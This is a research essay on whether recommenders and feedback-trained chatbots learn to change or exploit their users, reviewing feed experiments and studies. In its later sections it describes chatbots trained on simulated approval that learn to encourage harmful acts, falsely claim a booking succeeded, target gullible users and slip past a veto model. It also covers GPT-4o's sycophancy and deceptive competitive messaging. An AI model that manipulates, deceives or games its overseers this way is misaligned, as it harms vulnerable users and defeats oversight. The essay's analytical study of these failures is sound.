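Ie and colleagues built the same kind of influence into a simulated recommender before they tested SlateQ on YouTube. They wanted to study "how our RL methods learn to influence user interests". Of the simulation's 20 topics, 14 have mostly low-quality documents and 6 have mostly high-quality ones. Users choose documents by topic and discover the quality only afterwards. Consuming a document nudges the user's interest in its topic, usually in the direction it already leans, and high-quality documents make the session last longer. A recommender that plans ahead can therefore accept a shorter session now to move someone towards a better topic.

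In Ie and colleagues' simulation, the myopic recommenders raised total engagement by about 4.5% over random recommendations, and the best long-horizon recommender raised it by 9.7%. The long-horizon recommender also chose better documents, with an average quality of −0.31 against about −0.54 for the myopic ones, on a scale where topic averages ran from −3 to 3. However, good documents lengthen sessions even if users' interests stay the same, so a long-horizon recommender would favour them anyway. Ie and colleagues didn't repeat the simulation with fixed interests, which would have shown how much of the gain came from changing users' interests.

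The shift in this simulation sounds benign because the researchers defined quality independently of engagement. A platform has no such measure readily available. If it estimated quality from how long people stay, a topic that made people stay longer would be better by definition, and moving users towards it would look like an improvement.

### Product tests as a second optimizer

A company can select for long-term results without training any model for them. Engineers constantly propose changes to the ranking formula, the training data or the layout, test them on some users, and keep the versions that do best. The company then acts as an optimizer on top of the models, much like the outer loop in population-based training.

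Suppose engineers train two rankers only for the next click. The first shows new users three items of an unfamiliar kind, only because the team wanted more data on new channels. If those items change users' tastes as in plan B, the second ranker gets more clicks in a test that stops after four items, but the first gets more in a test that runs for ten, by 6.5 to 5.0. After the longer test, the company launches the first ranker, though nobody intended or noticed a change in taste.

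Small effects can add up over many rounds of testing. Suppose ten versions of a recommender do equally well at first but differ by chance in their effect on users' later activity, with a standard deviation of 0.1%. If the tests measure this effect exactly, choosing the best version raises later activity by about 0.15% on average, and fifty such rounds raise it by about 8%. Real tests are noisier, but large platforms can detect very small differences. Cai and colleagues say that a 0.1% rise in daily users is statistically significant on short-video platforms, and they followed their own test for more than 100 days.

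A test can select for a lasting change only if it runs long enough for the change to affect the score and each user stays with the same version. Many tests are too short. Hohnhold and colleagues write that a typical test lasts a few days, while changes in behaviour can take several months. A short test mostly rewards what people respond to immediately, as myopic training does.

Given the second condition, Google's daily groups could also be used to reduce a version's incentive to change its users. If the group consists of new users every day, a version never serves the people it changed the day before, so it gets little credit for changing them. This resembles Krueger and colleagues' context swapping, except that users move between versions instead of learners moving between environments. Google used the comparison for the opposite purpose, to measure the lasting effect and then include it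 in the objective.

### Creators as a third

People who make videos and posts also respond to the ranking. A creator who sees that a post mocking a politician reaches more people than a holiday photo has a reason to post more like it. The company chooses the ranking model and the model chooses among the available items, but creators change which items are available. Jiang and colleagues found that a steady supply of new items offers protection, but that protection would weaken if creators made the new items as similar as possible to whatever already did well.

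Creators can also plan for long-term effects on viewers, even when the ranker isn't optimized for them. A channel might publish a few introductory videos on an obscure game, accept a small audience for them, and earn more once viewers have acquired a taste for the game. This only requires the ranker to respond to what viewers currently click on. A creator benefits less than the platform would, though, because viewers who have learned to like the game may watch someone else's videos about it.

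Product tests mostly miss how creators adapt to a recommender. Hohnhold and colleagues warn that experiments that assign users to different versions can't capture how advertisers and publishers react. The same applies to creators, whose videos go to users in both groups. If a new ranking formula leads creators to make angrier videos, users with the old formula will see angrier videos too, so comparing the two groups will understate the formula's effect.

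### What outsiders can't see

Public sources leave out much of what an outsider would need to answer this question. Chen and colleagues don't list the activities in YouTube's reward, Ie and colleagues give neither the maximum horizon nor a number for the overall gain in engagement, and Gauci and colleagues give no effect sizes for notifications. Google's slides became public through a lawsuit, with many pages redacted. X's published code shows which immediate responses its ranking model predicts, but not how long the company tests a change, or which versions it rejected and why.

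For the models, it would be most useful for companies to disclose the reward, the discount factor and the result of a live comparison with a myopic version, as in the SlateQ test but with figures. For product tests, it would be most useful to disclose the measure that decides a launch, how long the tests run, and whether users keep the same version throughout. If a company reported how the winning and losing versions changed both total engagement and the mix of topics people chose, others could check whether it tends to launch versions that shift people's choices in a particular way.

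Some platforms already have users who could serve as a comparison group. Collis explains in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that Facebook runs thousands of A/B tests every day and holds some users back from all the changes to measure their combined effect over the longer term. Comparing this group's activity with everyone else's shows how the changes affected engagement, but not how they affected preferences, because the two groups are also using different versions of the product.

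A modified version of Google's post-period could help test whether feeds change their users. Google only needed to give both groups the same search ad system, but a personalized feed running on the same software still shows people different items if their histories differ. The platform would therefore have to offer both groups the same fixed menu of items for a while and record what they chose. A lasting difference in their choices would be evidence that the earlier feeds had changed users' tastes or given them new information.

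## Have feeds been shown to change what people want or believe?

In April 2021, Freitas-Groff asked on a public forum for evidence of Russell's claim that social media algorithms change what their users want. Experiments have since shown that feeds can shift political attitudes, though the average shifts are small and some large experiments found none. Researchers have hardly tested whether feeds change tastes, and they haven't tested whether any recommender came to change people because doing so raised engagement.

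### The by-product explanation

One reply to *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* suggested asking why training picks one model over another, rather than whether an algorithm intends anything. The commenter asked whether training would pick a model that showed less extreme political content if such content didn't make people's views any more predictable. The commenter guessed that it would pick the same model, because extreme content also gets clicks in the short term. If so, any radicalization is a by-product of serving people's current tastes.

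Another participant, a sceptic, gave a reason to expect this in response to stories of people whose views became extreme after they watched a lot of partisan news. Such changes probably take prolonged exposure, the sceptic argued, so a recommender would have to show someone many videos of the same kind. Each click on those videos brings an immediate reward, and together these rewards should be far larger than anything the platform gains from the viewer's changed behaviour later. For example, if 40 videos get 20 clicks immediately and change the viewer enough to produce one more click later, the change is worth as much as raising the videos' click rate by 2.5 percentage points.

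This makes it unlikely that later clicks are the main reason a recommender shows political videos. But training compares alternatives, so if two series of videos each get 20 immediate clicks and one changes people in a way that leads to one extra click later, training would favour that series, provided it can detect so small a difference.

A ranker can also widen the differences in what users see and engage with, without changing anyone's taste, by giving people more of what they already respond to. Moehring (2023), in *Personalized Rankings and User Engagement*, studied Reddit's largest politics community, where people share and discuss news articles. Moehring used Reddit's published ranking code to find cases where one post narrowly overtook another, and estimated that moving from second to first place brings a post 43.6% more comments. Moehring then modeled each user's tastes to predict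 the effects of a personalized ranking that maximized engagement. Users who normally engaged with credible publishers would continue to do so, while users who normally engaged with less credible ones would see and comment on even more of their articles. The model doesn't address whether the extra articles would then change their readers.

A commenter on a similar LessWrong question about AI marketing tools said the correct explanation matters because it affects which strategies a system is likely to pick when new ones become available. A ranker that shows extreme posts only because they get clicks today will drop them once something else gets more clicks. If training had selected the ranker for changing people, the ranker would also favour any more effective way of changing them.

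### Shah's criticism of the evidence

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah wrote in a short Alignment Forum post that people often worry about recommenders being addictive or creating filter bubbles, but that as far as he could tell they didn't have very good arguments. He had looked only at widely read sources and allowed that better arguments might exist elsewhere.

One of the works Shah criticized was an essay by Vendrov and Nixon, which blamed recommenders for harm to relationships, reduced cognitive capacity and political radicalization. In October 2021 they added a note agreeing with Shah that the evidence for these harms was "quite weak and speculative", though they said their main argument didn't depend on it.

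Shah was also unimpressed by a podcast interview with Tristan Harris, a prominent critic of technology companies. The interviewer pointed out that WhatsApp has bad outcomes too, even though it has no recommender, so recommenders might not be the cause. Harris replied that WhatsApp was terrible, which Shah thought missed the point. Shah also rejected the idea that companies prove their critics right when they change their products, because public pressure could explain the changes whether or not the original problem was serious.

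One commenter found some of the informal theories plausible enough to believe unless data contradicted them. Shah replied that on a question this complicated, such theories are only slightly better than guessing, and even medium-quality data should override them. Another commenter argued that companies' incentive to spend billions on systems that maximize time on their platforms was an obvious reason for concern. Shah agreed that this was a reason to consider the hypothesis, but not to conclude that the harm was likely, and said the data he had seen didn't favour it.

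Shah's standard seems right, and the data have improved since he wrote.

### Exposure, information, attitudes and taste

Researchers who say that a feed "changed" people may mean different things. Suppose someone's feed starts to show chess videos. At first, only their exposure has changed. If they learn that a good chess channel exists, they have new information. If they come to admire one of the players, their attitude to that player has changed. Their taste has changed if they would now pick chess over cookery from the same options, and knowing about the channel would not have been enough to make them do so.

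The boundaries aren't always clear. A participant in Freitas-Groff's thread asked whether people who disagree about abortion differ in their preferences or in their information, a question that has no simple answer. But the distinction matters for what an experiment can show. Researchers can measure exposure with bots alone and attitudes with surveys. To measure taste, they could use the fixed menu described earlier, if both groups had the same information. The main experiments on feeds have measured exposure and attitudes.

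### Bots and short sessions on YouTube

Critics have often accused YouTube of leading viewers to more extreme videos. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, tested whether its recommendations were more partisan than what people chose for themselves. They took the viewing histories of 125 real users, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right channels, and ran four logged-in bots for each user. All four bots first watched the same 60 videos from the user's history. One then watched the user's next 60 videos, while the other three followed YouTube's recommendations. Of those three, one always took the top video in the sidebar, one picked at random from the sidebar, and one picked at random from the home page.

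On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real users did. The gap was largest for the most partisan users. In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos, and far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos. This took no longer after a history of 120 videos than after a history of 30. The home page changed more slowly, especially after the longer history.

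These results count against the simple story that YouTube keeps pushing people towards the extremes. They test the first part of Russell's claim, that feeds change people, only indirectly, because bots have no tastes to change. Hosseinmardi and colleagues attribute the gap between real users' viewing and the recommendations to the users' own preferences, but earlier recommendations may have shaped those preferences. If YouTube had drawn someone into far-right politics in 2018, that person would appear in this experiment as a user with strong preferences and a recommender that moderated what they watched. The viewing histories date from October 2021 to December 2022, after YouTube substantially changed its algorithm in 2019.

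Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, tested people instead of bots. They built a website that resembled YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 participants in total, using videos about gun control and the minimum wage. In the first three experiments, people answered a survey, came back a week later, watched or skipped an initial video, and then chose further videos from menus of four. Under the "slanted" system, three of the four options took the same side as the video just watched, compared with two under the "balanced" system. After five videos, participants answered another survey. They watched for an average of 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*.

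The slanted system changed which videos people watched and how long they stayed on the site, but it barely changed their attitudes towards the policies, the other party or the media. The fourth experiment tested "rabbit holes" by assigning people to a series of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. These videos also had little effect on attitudes.

This study bears directly on the first part of the claim and finds no large immediate effect. But the slanted and balanced systems in the first three experiments were fairly similar. Over four rounds, someone who picked at random would choose about 2.5 videos on the initial video's side under the slanted system and 2 under the balanced one. Liu and colleagues found that the initial video affected ideological moderates, so the videos could persuade some people. They caution that their experiments can't rule out effects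 from long-term exposure or on small, susceptible groups.

In a longer experiment with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users, nudges led people to watch more balanced news but had no detectable effect on their attitudes.

### A week with more or fewer hostile posts

Changing which side of an issue people see may have less effect than changing how hostile the posts are. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024; final version in *Science*, November 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested this on X during the 2024 US presidential campaign. Affective polarization is dislike of people in the other party, whatever one thinks of their policies.

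The 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that rearranged their "For You" feeds as they opened them. A language model scored each political post for eight features, including support for partisan violence, opposition to bipartisanship and distrust of the other side. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile. For the first three days, the extension changed nothing. For the next seven, it moved hostile posts far down some users' feeds and inserted extra ones into others'. Each treatment had its own control group. The numbers below come from the 2024 preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes and Partisan Animosity*.

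| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Exposure to hostile posts, compared with controls | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party afterwards, on a 100-point scale | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| 95% interval for that change | 0.15 to 4.06 | −4.79 to −0.17 |
| Anger reported while using the feed, on a 100-point scale | −5.05 | +5.13 |

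Most participants said they hadn't noticed any effect of the extension, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The effects on anger and sadness didn't show up in the survey after the experiment. The two shifts in warmth are similar even though one treatment changed exposure about four times as much as the other, but the intervals are wide enough that the true effects could differ a lot.

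This experiment is good evidence for the first part of Russell's claim as it applies to attitudes. However, an outside expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain noted that it measured only short-term effects, during the most heated phase of an election, on users whose feeds already contained a lot of politics.

The second part of the claim is that the change raises engagement. The preprint reports no significant effect on visits, time spent, reposts or likes. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. If that is generally true, a ranker might promote hostile posts simply because they are political. Piccardi and colleagues infer that any effect on engagement must be small, but their estimates are too imprecise to establish this. The repost rate was 1.07% among people who saw more hostile posts and 0.52% among their controls,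 and even that difference wasn't statistically significant.

The experiment has no bearing on the third part, which concerns training, because the researchers decided which posts to move.

### Switching a feed off and switching it on

During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta to replace the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. According to the summary in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), the change reduced engagement and substantially altered the political content people saw, but had no detectable effect on their polarization or political attitudes.

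This looks like evidence against the first part of the claim. But earlier work had only switched the algorithm off, for people who might have used it for years, as Gauthier's co-author Philine Widmer says in PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026). If the feed had already changed them and the change was lasting, switching it off would show no effect.

Gauthier and colleagues therefore tested switching between feeds in both directions on X in the summer of 2023. They asked 4,965 active US users which feed they used, then randomly assigned them to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. The users had to change the setting themselves, and about 85% reported keeping to their assigned feed most or all of the time. The table shows the effect of switching in percentage points, compared with people who started on the same feed and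 stayed on it.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on (1,206 users) | Algorithm switched off (3,759 users) |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gave priority to issues important to Republicans | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

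(The numbers of users include those who stayed on their original feed. Some outcomes have fewer responses.)

All five effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off were. On an index combining the questions on policy and current events, switching it on moved users 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% interval 0.04 to 0.21). The shift seems to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. Neither switch affected which party people identified with or how they felt about the other party. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that political identities may take much longer to shift than an experiment of several weeks allows.

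The algorithmic feed contained more political posts than the chronological one, and a larger share of them were conservative. Posts from activists made up 27.3% of the algorithmic feed, compared with 21.5% of the chronological feed, while posts from news organizations made up 11.3%, compared with 26.7%. Some of the change in attitudes could therefore have come from different information. Someone who reads less news and more posts from activists may learn different facts about Ukraine without changing what they value.

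### Did the effects last?

The algorithm's effects on X users probably outlast its use, but the experiment's evidence for this is indirect. It combines results from two different groups of people, because nobody in the experiment had the algorithm switched on and then off again.

People who had been on the algorithmic feed before the experiment kept their political views after about seven weeks without it. Their combined index moved by 0.02 standard deviations, slightly further in the conservative direction. The reported p-value of 0.453 implies a 95% interval from about −0.03 to 0.06, so a return of 0.12 in the other direction is very unlikely, and the study had enough participants to detect one.

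Gauthier and colleagues also found a plausible mechanism. People newly exposed to the algorithm began to follow more conservative activists. X's chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, so these choices affect what people see even after they turn the algorithm off. The researchers' browser extension could record both feeds for each person who ran it, regardless of which they used. Among users who started on the chronological feed, the share of posts in that feed from conservative accounts was 9.0 percentage points higher for those assigned to the algorithm than for those who stayed on the chronological feed. This comparison relies on a small subsample, but it shows how a temporary change in ranking can have a lasting effect on exposure.

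Following an account isn't clear evidence of a new taste, because the algorithm may only have shown people accounts they would already have liked.

Switching the algorithm on and switching it off may also have had different effects because people who had chosen the chronological feed were unlike the rest. They had changed X's default setting, and on average they were older, more educated and more frequent users. Gauthier and colleagues still found the difference after adjusting for such characteristics, but they acknowledge that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could contribute to it. A direct test would assign people to the algorithm for several weeks, return a random half of them to the chronological feed, and survey everyone again some months later.

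Experiments in which people leave a platform also fit the explanation based on followed accounts, because leaving removes both those accounts and the ranking. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook became less polarized. In a similar experiment in 2020, deactivation lowered self-reported net votes for Trump, but the effect missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

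Gauthier and colleagues warn that platforms can alter their algorithms during a study without the researchers knowing. This is another difficulty for any comparison between a platform's usual feed and an alternative, including the Meta experiments. If a company made its usual feed milder around an election, switching the algorithm off would show a smaller effect than it would in ordinary times.

### What null results leave open

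An experiment that runs for several weeks can miss an effect that builds up slowly. If a feed moved people's attitudes by 0.002 standard deviations per week, the total after seven weeks would be 0.014, far too small for an experiment like the one on X to detect. If the shifts kept adding up for five years, the total would be about 0.5, roughly four times the effect that Gauthier and colleagues found.

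An average can also miss a large effect on a few people. If 1% of users move by a full standard deviation and the rest don't move at all, the average change is 0.01 standard deviations. Researchers would need about 157,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a change that small, unless they could reduce the noise by adjusting for earlier attitudes. Recruiting more of the people who seem most susceptible would be more practical. Hosseinmardi and colleagues did something similar when they chose many histories with far-right viewing, although such histories made up only about 1% of their larger sample.

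Comparisons between groups also miss any effect of a feed on what politicians and activists write, just as product tests miss how creators adapt.

None of this is evidence that such effects exist. The null results make large, quick and widespread changes in the measured attitudes unlikely, at least on the platforms and at the times studied. Short-term positive results need the same caution. If hostile posts kept cooling people's feelings by two points every week, the total drop would exceed the entire 100-point scale within a year, so the effect must level off. It could also fade once the posts stop, as the effect on anger apparently did.

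### Why a change in users doesn't show selection

The X experiment provides the clearest evidence that a platform's own algorithm changes political attitudes. It doesn't show why the algorithm promotes conservative content and activists, because three possible explanations would produce the same shift in attitudes. First, the shift may be a by-product of promoting posts that get more immediate responses. This fits the finding that posts in the algorithmic feed had about 13,200 likes on average, against about 2,800 in the chronological feed. Second, the company may have made choices that favour some accounts. Gauthier and colleagues say that the effects depend on the owner's preferences, but they also cite an earlier study which found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the platform. Third, training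 or product testing may have favoured these posts because the people they persuade use X more later on.

Even the second part of Russell's claim remains open. Switching the algorithm on raised an index of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations, but the algorithmic feed would be more engaging even if it didn't change users' opinions. Giving both groups the same feed afterwards, like the post-period in Google's ad studies, could show whether the new opinions contributed to the increase.

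Outsiders can partly test whether a payoff from changing people affects a feed's recommendations by estimating what engagement alone would produce. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* describes an audit with bots that used this approach. The researchers predicted the partisan mix that TikTok would recommend based only on public measures such as plays, likes, comments and shares, and compared it with what the bots received. A gap between the two would mean that something else affects the recommendations. That could be a payoff from changing people, but it could just as well be a company policy or a private signal such as watch time.

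### An experiment that could test selection

A platform could test the third part by both comparing items with equal immediate appeal and retraining the recommender without the reward for changing people, the two methods suggested earlier for telling drift from exploitation. The test could use harmless subjects such as chess, baking and trains, because the claim about training isn't specific to politics.

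1. The platform measures how much each subject changes people. It shows a few items on one subject to randomly chosen users who are new to it, waits several weeks, and then offers these users and a control group the same fixed menu. The extra clicks in the first group are the subject's later gain. The click rate when the items first appear is its immediate appeal.
2. Engineers train two recommenders on the same logs with the same settings. One receives the normal reward. For the other, they subtract a subject's later gain whenever the recommender shows that subject to someone new to it, so changing people no longer pays. The reward still includes other long-term effects, such as whether users leave.
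3. They compare what the two recommenders show to new users, and repeat the training for several rounds, because an incentive to plan ahead may emerge only after repeated retraining.

Suppose chess and baking both have an immediate click rate of 10%, but seeing chess leads to half an extra click per user later and seeing baking leads to none. If the normal recommender gives chess 14% of its slots and the corrected one gives it 10%, the later clicks caused the difference, and training selected for the change in users. If both give chess the same share, the by-product explanation is enough, even if thousands of users take up chess as a result.

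The later gain could come from users learning about channels rather than from a change in their tastes. The platform could separate these effects by telling everyone about the same chess and baking channels before offering the fixed menu. Training would reward either kind of gain, but only a change in taste would support Russell's claim as he stated it.

If the two recommenders behaved alike, the reason might be that the training could not detect a later gain. Engineers could check this by adding made-up later clicks on randomly chosen topics to a copy of the logs, training a model on that copy, and increasing the false gain until the model began to favour those topics. No user would have to see the model's recommendations. If the false gain had to be ten times larger than any real one, Freitas-Groff would be right that the benefit of changing people is too small to detect amid the noise,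 at least for that system.

Product tests need a separate check because a company can select for later gains that the recommender's training misses. The company could take past versions of the recommender that did equally well in the first few days of testing and check whether the ones it launched showed more of the subjects with a high later gain than the ones it rejected.

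## Do systems rewarded by people's responses learn to exploit people?

Only a platform could run the experiment just described on its own recommender, but researchers can train other systems on people's responses and inspect what those systems learn. They have trained adversaries that steer players in laboratory games, and language models that compete for approval, sales or votes. This work bears on the third part of Russell's claim, that training selects behaviour because of its effect on people. Nearly all of these studies used simulated people during training.

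### Adversaries trained on a model of human choice

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) built systems to push people towards choices the researchers had picked in advance. Reinforcement learning needs far more interactions than human players can provide, so the researchers worked in two stages.

1. They fitted a "learner model" to records of people playing a game under ordinary conditions. The model was a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of what has happened so far and uses it to predict the player's next choice.
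2. They froze that model and trained a second system, the adversary, against it. The adversary controlled what the simulated player saw or won, and earned a reward when the player did what the researchers wanted.

The trained adversary then played against new people. In two of the three games, the learner model tracked each person's choices and passed its summary to the adversary.

In the simplest game, participants repeatedly picked one of two squares and saw either a smiling face, worth one cent, or a sad one. The adversary had to make them prefer a target square, but it also had to assign exactly 25 smiles to each square. It put smiles on the target when the player was likely to pick it, and on the other square when the player was unlikely to pick that one, so many of the other square's smiles went unseen. The 157 participants picked the target 70% of the time, compared with 50% for an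 even split. This preference need not have cost them money, since a player who always picked the same square would have won 25 cents with either one.

The adversary relied on an accurate model of its opponent. When trained against the learner model fitted to people, it got that model to make the target choice 76.4% of the time. An adversary trained against a Q-learning algorithm got the same model to do so only 58.1% of the time. Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated tampering policy might likewise fail with real users.

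In another game, participants pressed a key when they saw a common shape and held back when they saw a rare one. This adversary couldn't see how anyone responded and controlled only where the rare ones appeared in a series of 350 shapes. It put more of them towards the end, when people were more likely to make mistakes. Participants made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

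The third game is the closest to plan B. In each of ten rounds, a human investor received 20 units and could send some to the adversary. The experimenters tripled whatever the investor sent, and the adversary chose how much to return. One version of the adversary earned a reward for its own takings, which in each round were

3 × investment − repayment.

A generous repayment lowers this reward now but can lead the investor to send more later, and the adversary receives three units for each one sent. The adversary learned to repay generously at first and then cut its repayments sharply, returning nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random. A version rewarded for equal earnings narrowed the earnings gap between the players, so the same method can serve a benign goal.

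In the games with squares and shapes, the researchers rewarded the adversary directly for steering people or causing errors. In the trust game, they rewarded it only for money, and it learned to build people's trust and exploit it because doing so earned money. A later paper, *Attractor Inversion*, argues that such adversaries change the pattern that a player's choices tend to settle into, rather than pushing each choice separately. It proposes using this idea to audit systems that control rewards.

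### Chatbots trained for simulated approval

A company could train a chatbot on its users' ratings without intending to manipulate anyone. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what such training might produce. Language models simulated the users by writing their backgrounds, playing their side of longer conversations and rating the chatbot's replies.

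In the main experiments, Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already received safety training. They collected its conversations in four settings, kept those with especially good or bad ratings, and trained the model to make the well-rated replies more likely and the badly rated ones less likely. They repeated this with each new version until the ratings stopped rising.

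| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like talk | Supporting a user's harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish, and even advise on how to carry it out |
| Help with bookings | Hiding the fact that the booking tool had failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky action, such as trying smoking | The user taking the action and enjoying it | To leave out the risks and encourage the action |
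| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The original model rarely behaved this way, apart from some bad advice on risky actions and a fair amount of political agreement. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. The same pattern appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters.

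The therapy and politics conversations lasted only one turn, so the chatbot couldn't benefit later from changing the user. It exploited what the user already wanted to hear, which a system trained only for the next response can also do. The advice on risky actions is more like user tampering, because the chatbot's first message affected what the user did, which then affected the ratings of its later replies. Williams and colleagues call that set-up unrealistic, since the simulated users enjoyed the harmful action and so rated the chatbot more highly. They also tried training over as many as ten steps, but the training was unstable and didn't produce significantly more harm than training over one or two.

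### Targeting a vulnerable minority

Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users to test whether the chatbot would still learn to exploit people if not everyone rewarded bad advice. The backgrounds of "gameable" users suggested that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, while those of the other users suggested that they could make their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while treating the other 98% appropriately. The effect persisted when the two groups differed in other ways and no one was described as gullible.

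A system rewarded for approval can get more of it by giving harmful advice only to gameable users. For example, using invented numbers, suppose ordinary users approve of honest advice 80% of the time and harmful advice 10% of the time, while gameable users approve of honest advice 20% of the time and harmful advice 90% of the time.

| The chatbot gives | Approval from all users |
|---|---|
| Honest advice to everyone | 78.8% |
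| Harmful advice to everyone | 11.6% |
| Harmful advice to the gameable 2%, honest advice to the rest | 80.2% |

Targeting raises average approval by only 1.4 points, but it raises approval among gameable users by 70. If the chatbot can recognize those users, it can learn from the large gain among them, so the gain doesn't have to be detectable in the average. A chatbot that couldn't tell users apart would get the most approval by being honest with everyone.

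Some of the models also wrote out their reasoning before replying, although the researchers hadn't trained them with such reasoning. These models almost always justified harmful advice to a gameable user as good for that user, even when this meant misreading the user's situation. Williams and colleagues call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning". They caution that the written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer, so it doesn't establish that the model intended to manipulate anyone.

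### Why the safeguards fell short

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They mixed standard safety examples into every round of training, but this reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, even when such examples made up 75% of the data. They also had a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, veto harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them. In different versions, the veto model was given a general instruction, given a list of principles, or told to score harm on a five-point scale. Another version used the vetoed conversations as examples of what not to do.

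Vetoing often helped, but no version of it was clearly the best. In the booking conversations, vetoing could stop the chatbot from claiming false success, but the chatbot then learned to steer users away from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The veto model had more trouble detecting this as harmful. In the therapy and politics conversations, vetoing removed most of the clearly harmful examples, but the chatbot still became harmful by learning from the borderline cases that remained.

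Standard tests didn't reliably reveal the problem either. Training on the ratings often didn't change the models' scores for toxic language or sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery). When only 2% of the therapy users were gameable, the scores were no different from the original model's. Adding safety examples improved some models' scores, but those models still gave harmful advice.

### The GPT-4o update

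OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began to roll it back three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's two accounts of this episode are more cautious than the common claim that it proves training on thumbs-up ratings produces flattery. The earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback" and mentions thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings only as part of how OpenAI generally trains its models.

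In its later account, dated 2 May, OpenAI said that the update had added a reward based on those ratings, alongside changes to memory, fresher data and other adjustments. Its "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial on its own but that together they may have contributed to sycophancy. The company believed that the changes had collectively weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It added that user feedback can sometimes favour agreeable replies, "likely amplifying the shift we saw". Neither account reports a test of the model retrained without the new reward, which would have shown how much the ratings mattered.

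Product testing also contributed to the sycophantic model's release. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test, which measured their immediate reactions, seemed to like it. OpenAI launched the update because of those positive signals and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

As described earlier, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That could help if people tire of flattery, as they do of clickbait in Carroll and colleagues' example. But a chatbot rewarded for satisfaction over months could also increase its reward by making people more dependent on it.

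### Competing for sales, votes and attention

A system may also learn to deceive when its reward depends on another party's choice. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people with different life stories said which they preferred. One method trained the model to imitate the winning message, and a second also trained it to predict what the simulated people thought of both messages. Another language model checked the results for deception and other harms.

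The headline figures are relative increases, often from a low base. The table shows results for the second method, where the gain is the number of percentage points by which the trained model's win rate against the untrained model exceeds 50%.

| Model and task | Gain in win rate | Harm measured | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sales | 5.9 | Misrepresented products | 2.28% | 2.60% |
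| Llama, elections | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Qwen, social media | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Llama, social media | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Harm rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure, all except the last row. The abstract reports a 4.9% gain in votes together with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, but the paper's results show that these figures come from different models trained with different methods, the gain from Llama and the rise from Qwen.

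El and Zou interpret the pattern as misalignment that emerges from competition, but the figures don't show that deception won the contests. The share of Llama's pitches that misrepresented products rose by only 0.32 percentage points after training. Even if each of those extra pitches had turned an even contest into a certain win, they would explain only about 0.16 points of the 5.9-point gain. On the same assumption, Qwen's extra disinformation would explain about 1.6 points of its 7.5-point gain. Most of both gains must have come from something else, such as livelier writing, unless the checker missed a lot of deception. Some of the false statements may also be mistakes. In one example, the source reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the trained model wrote 80.

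The sales training carried over to people. Participants preferred Llama's pitch after training to its pitch before training in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). They chose the description that would make them more likely to buy, so the test measured persuasion, not whether false claims had misled them.

### What flattering chatbots do to real users

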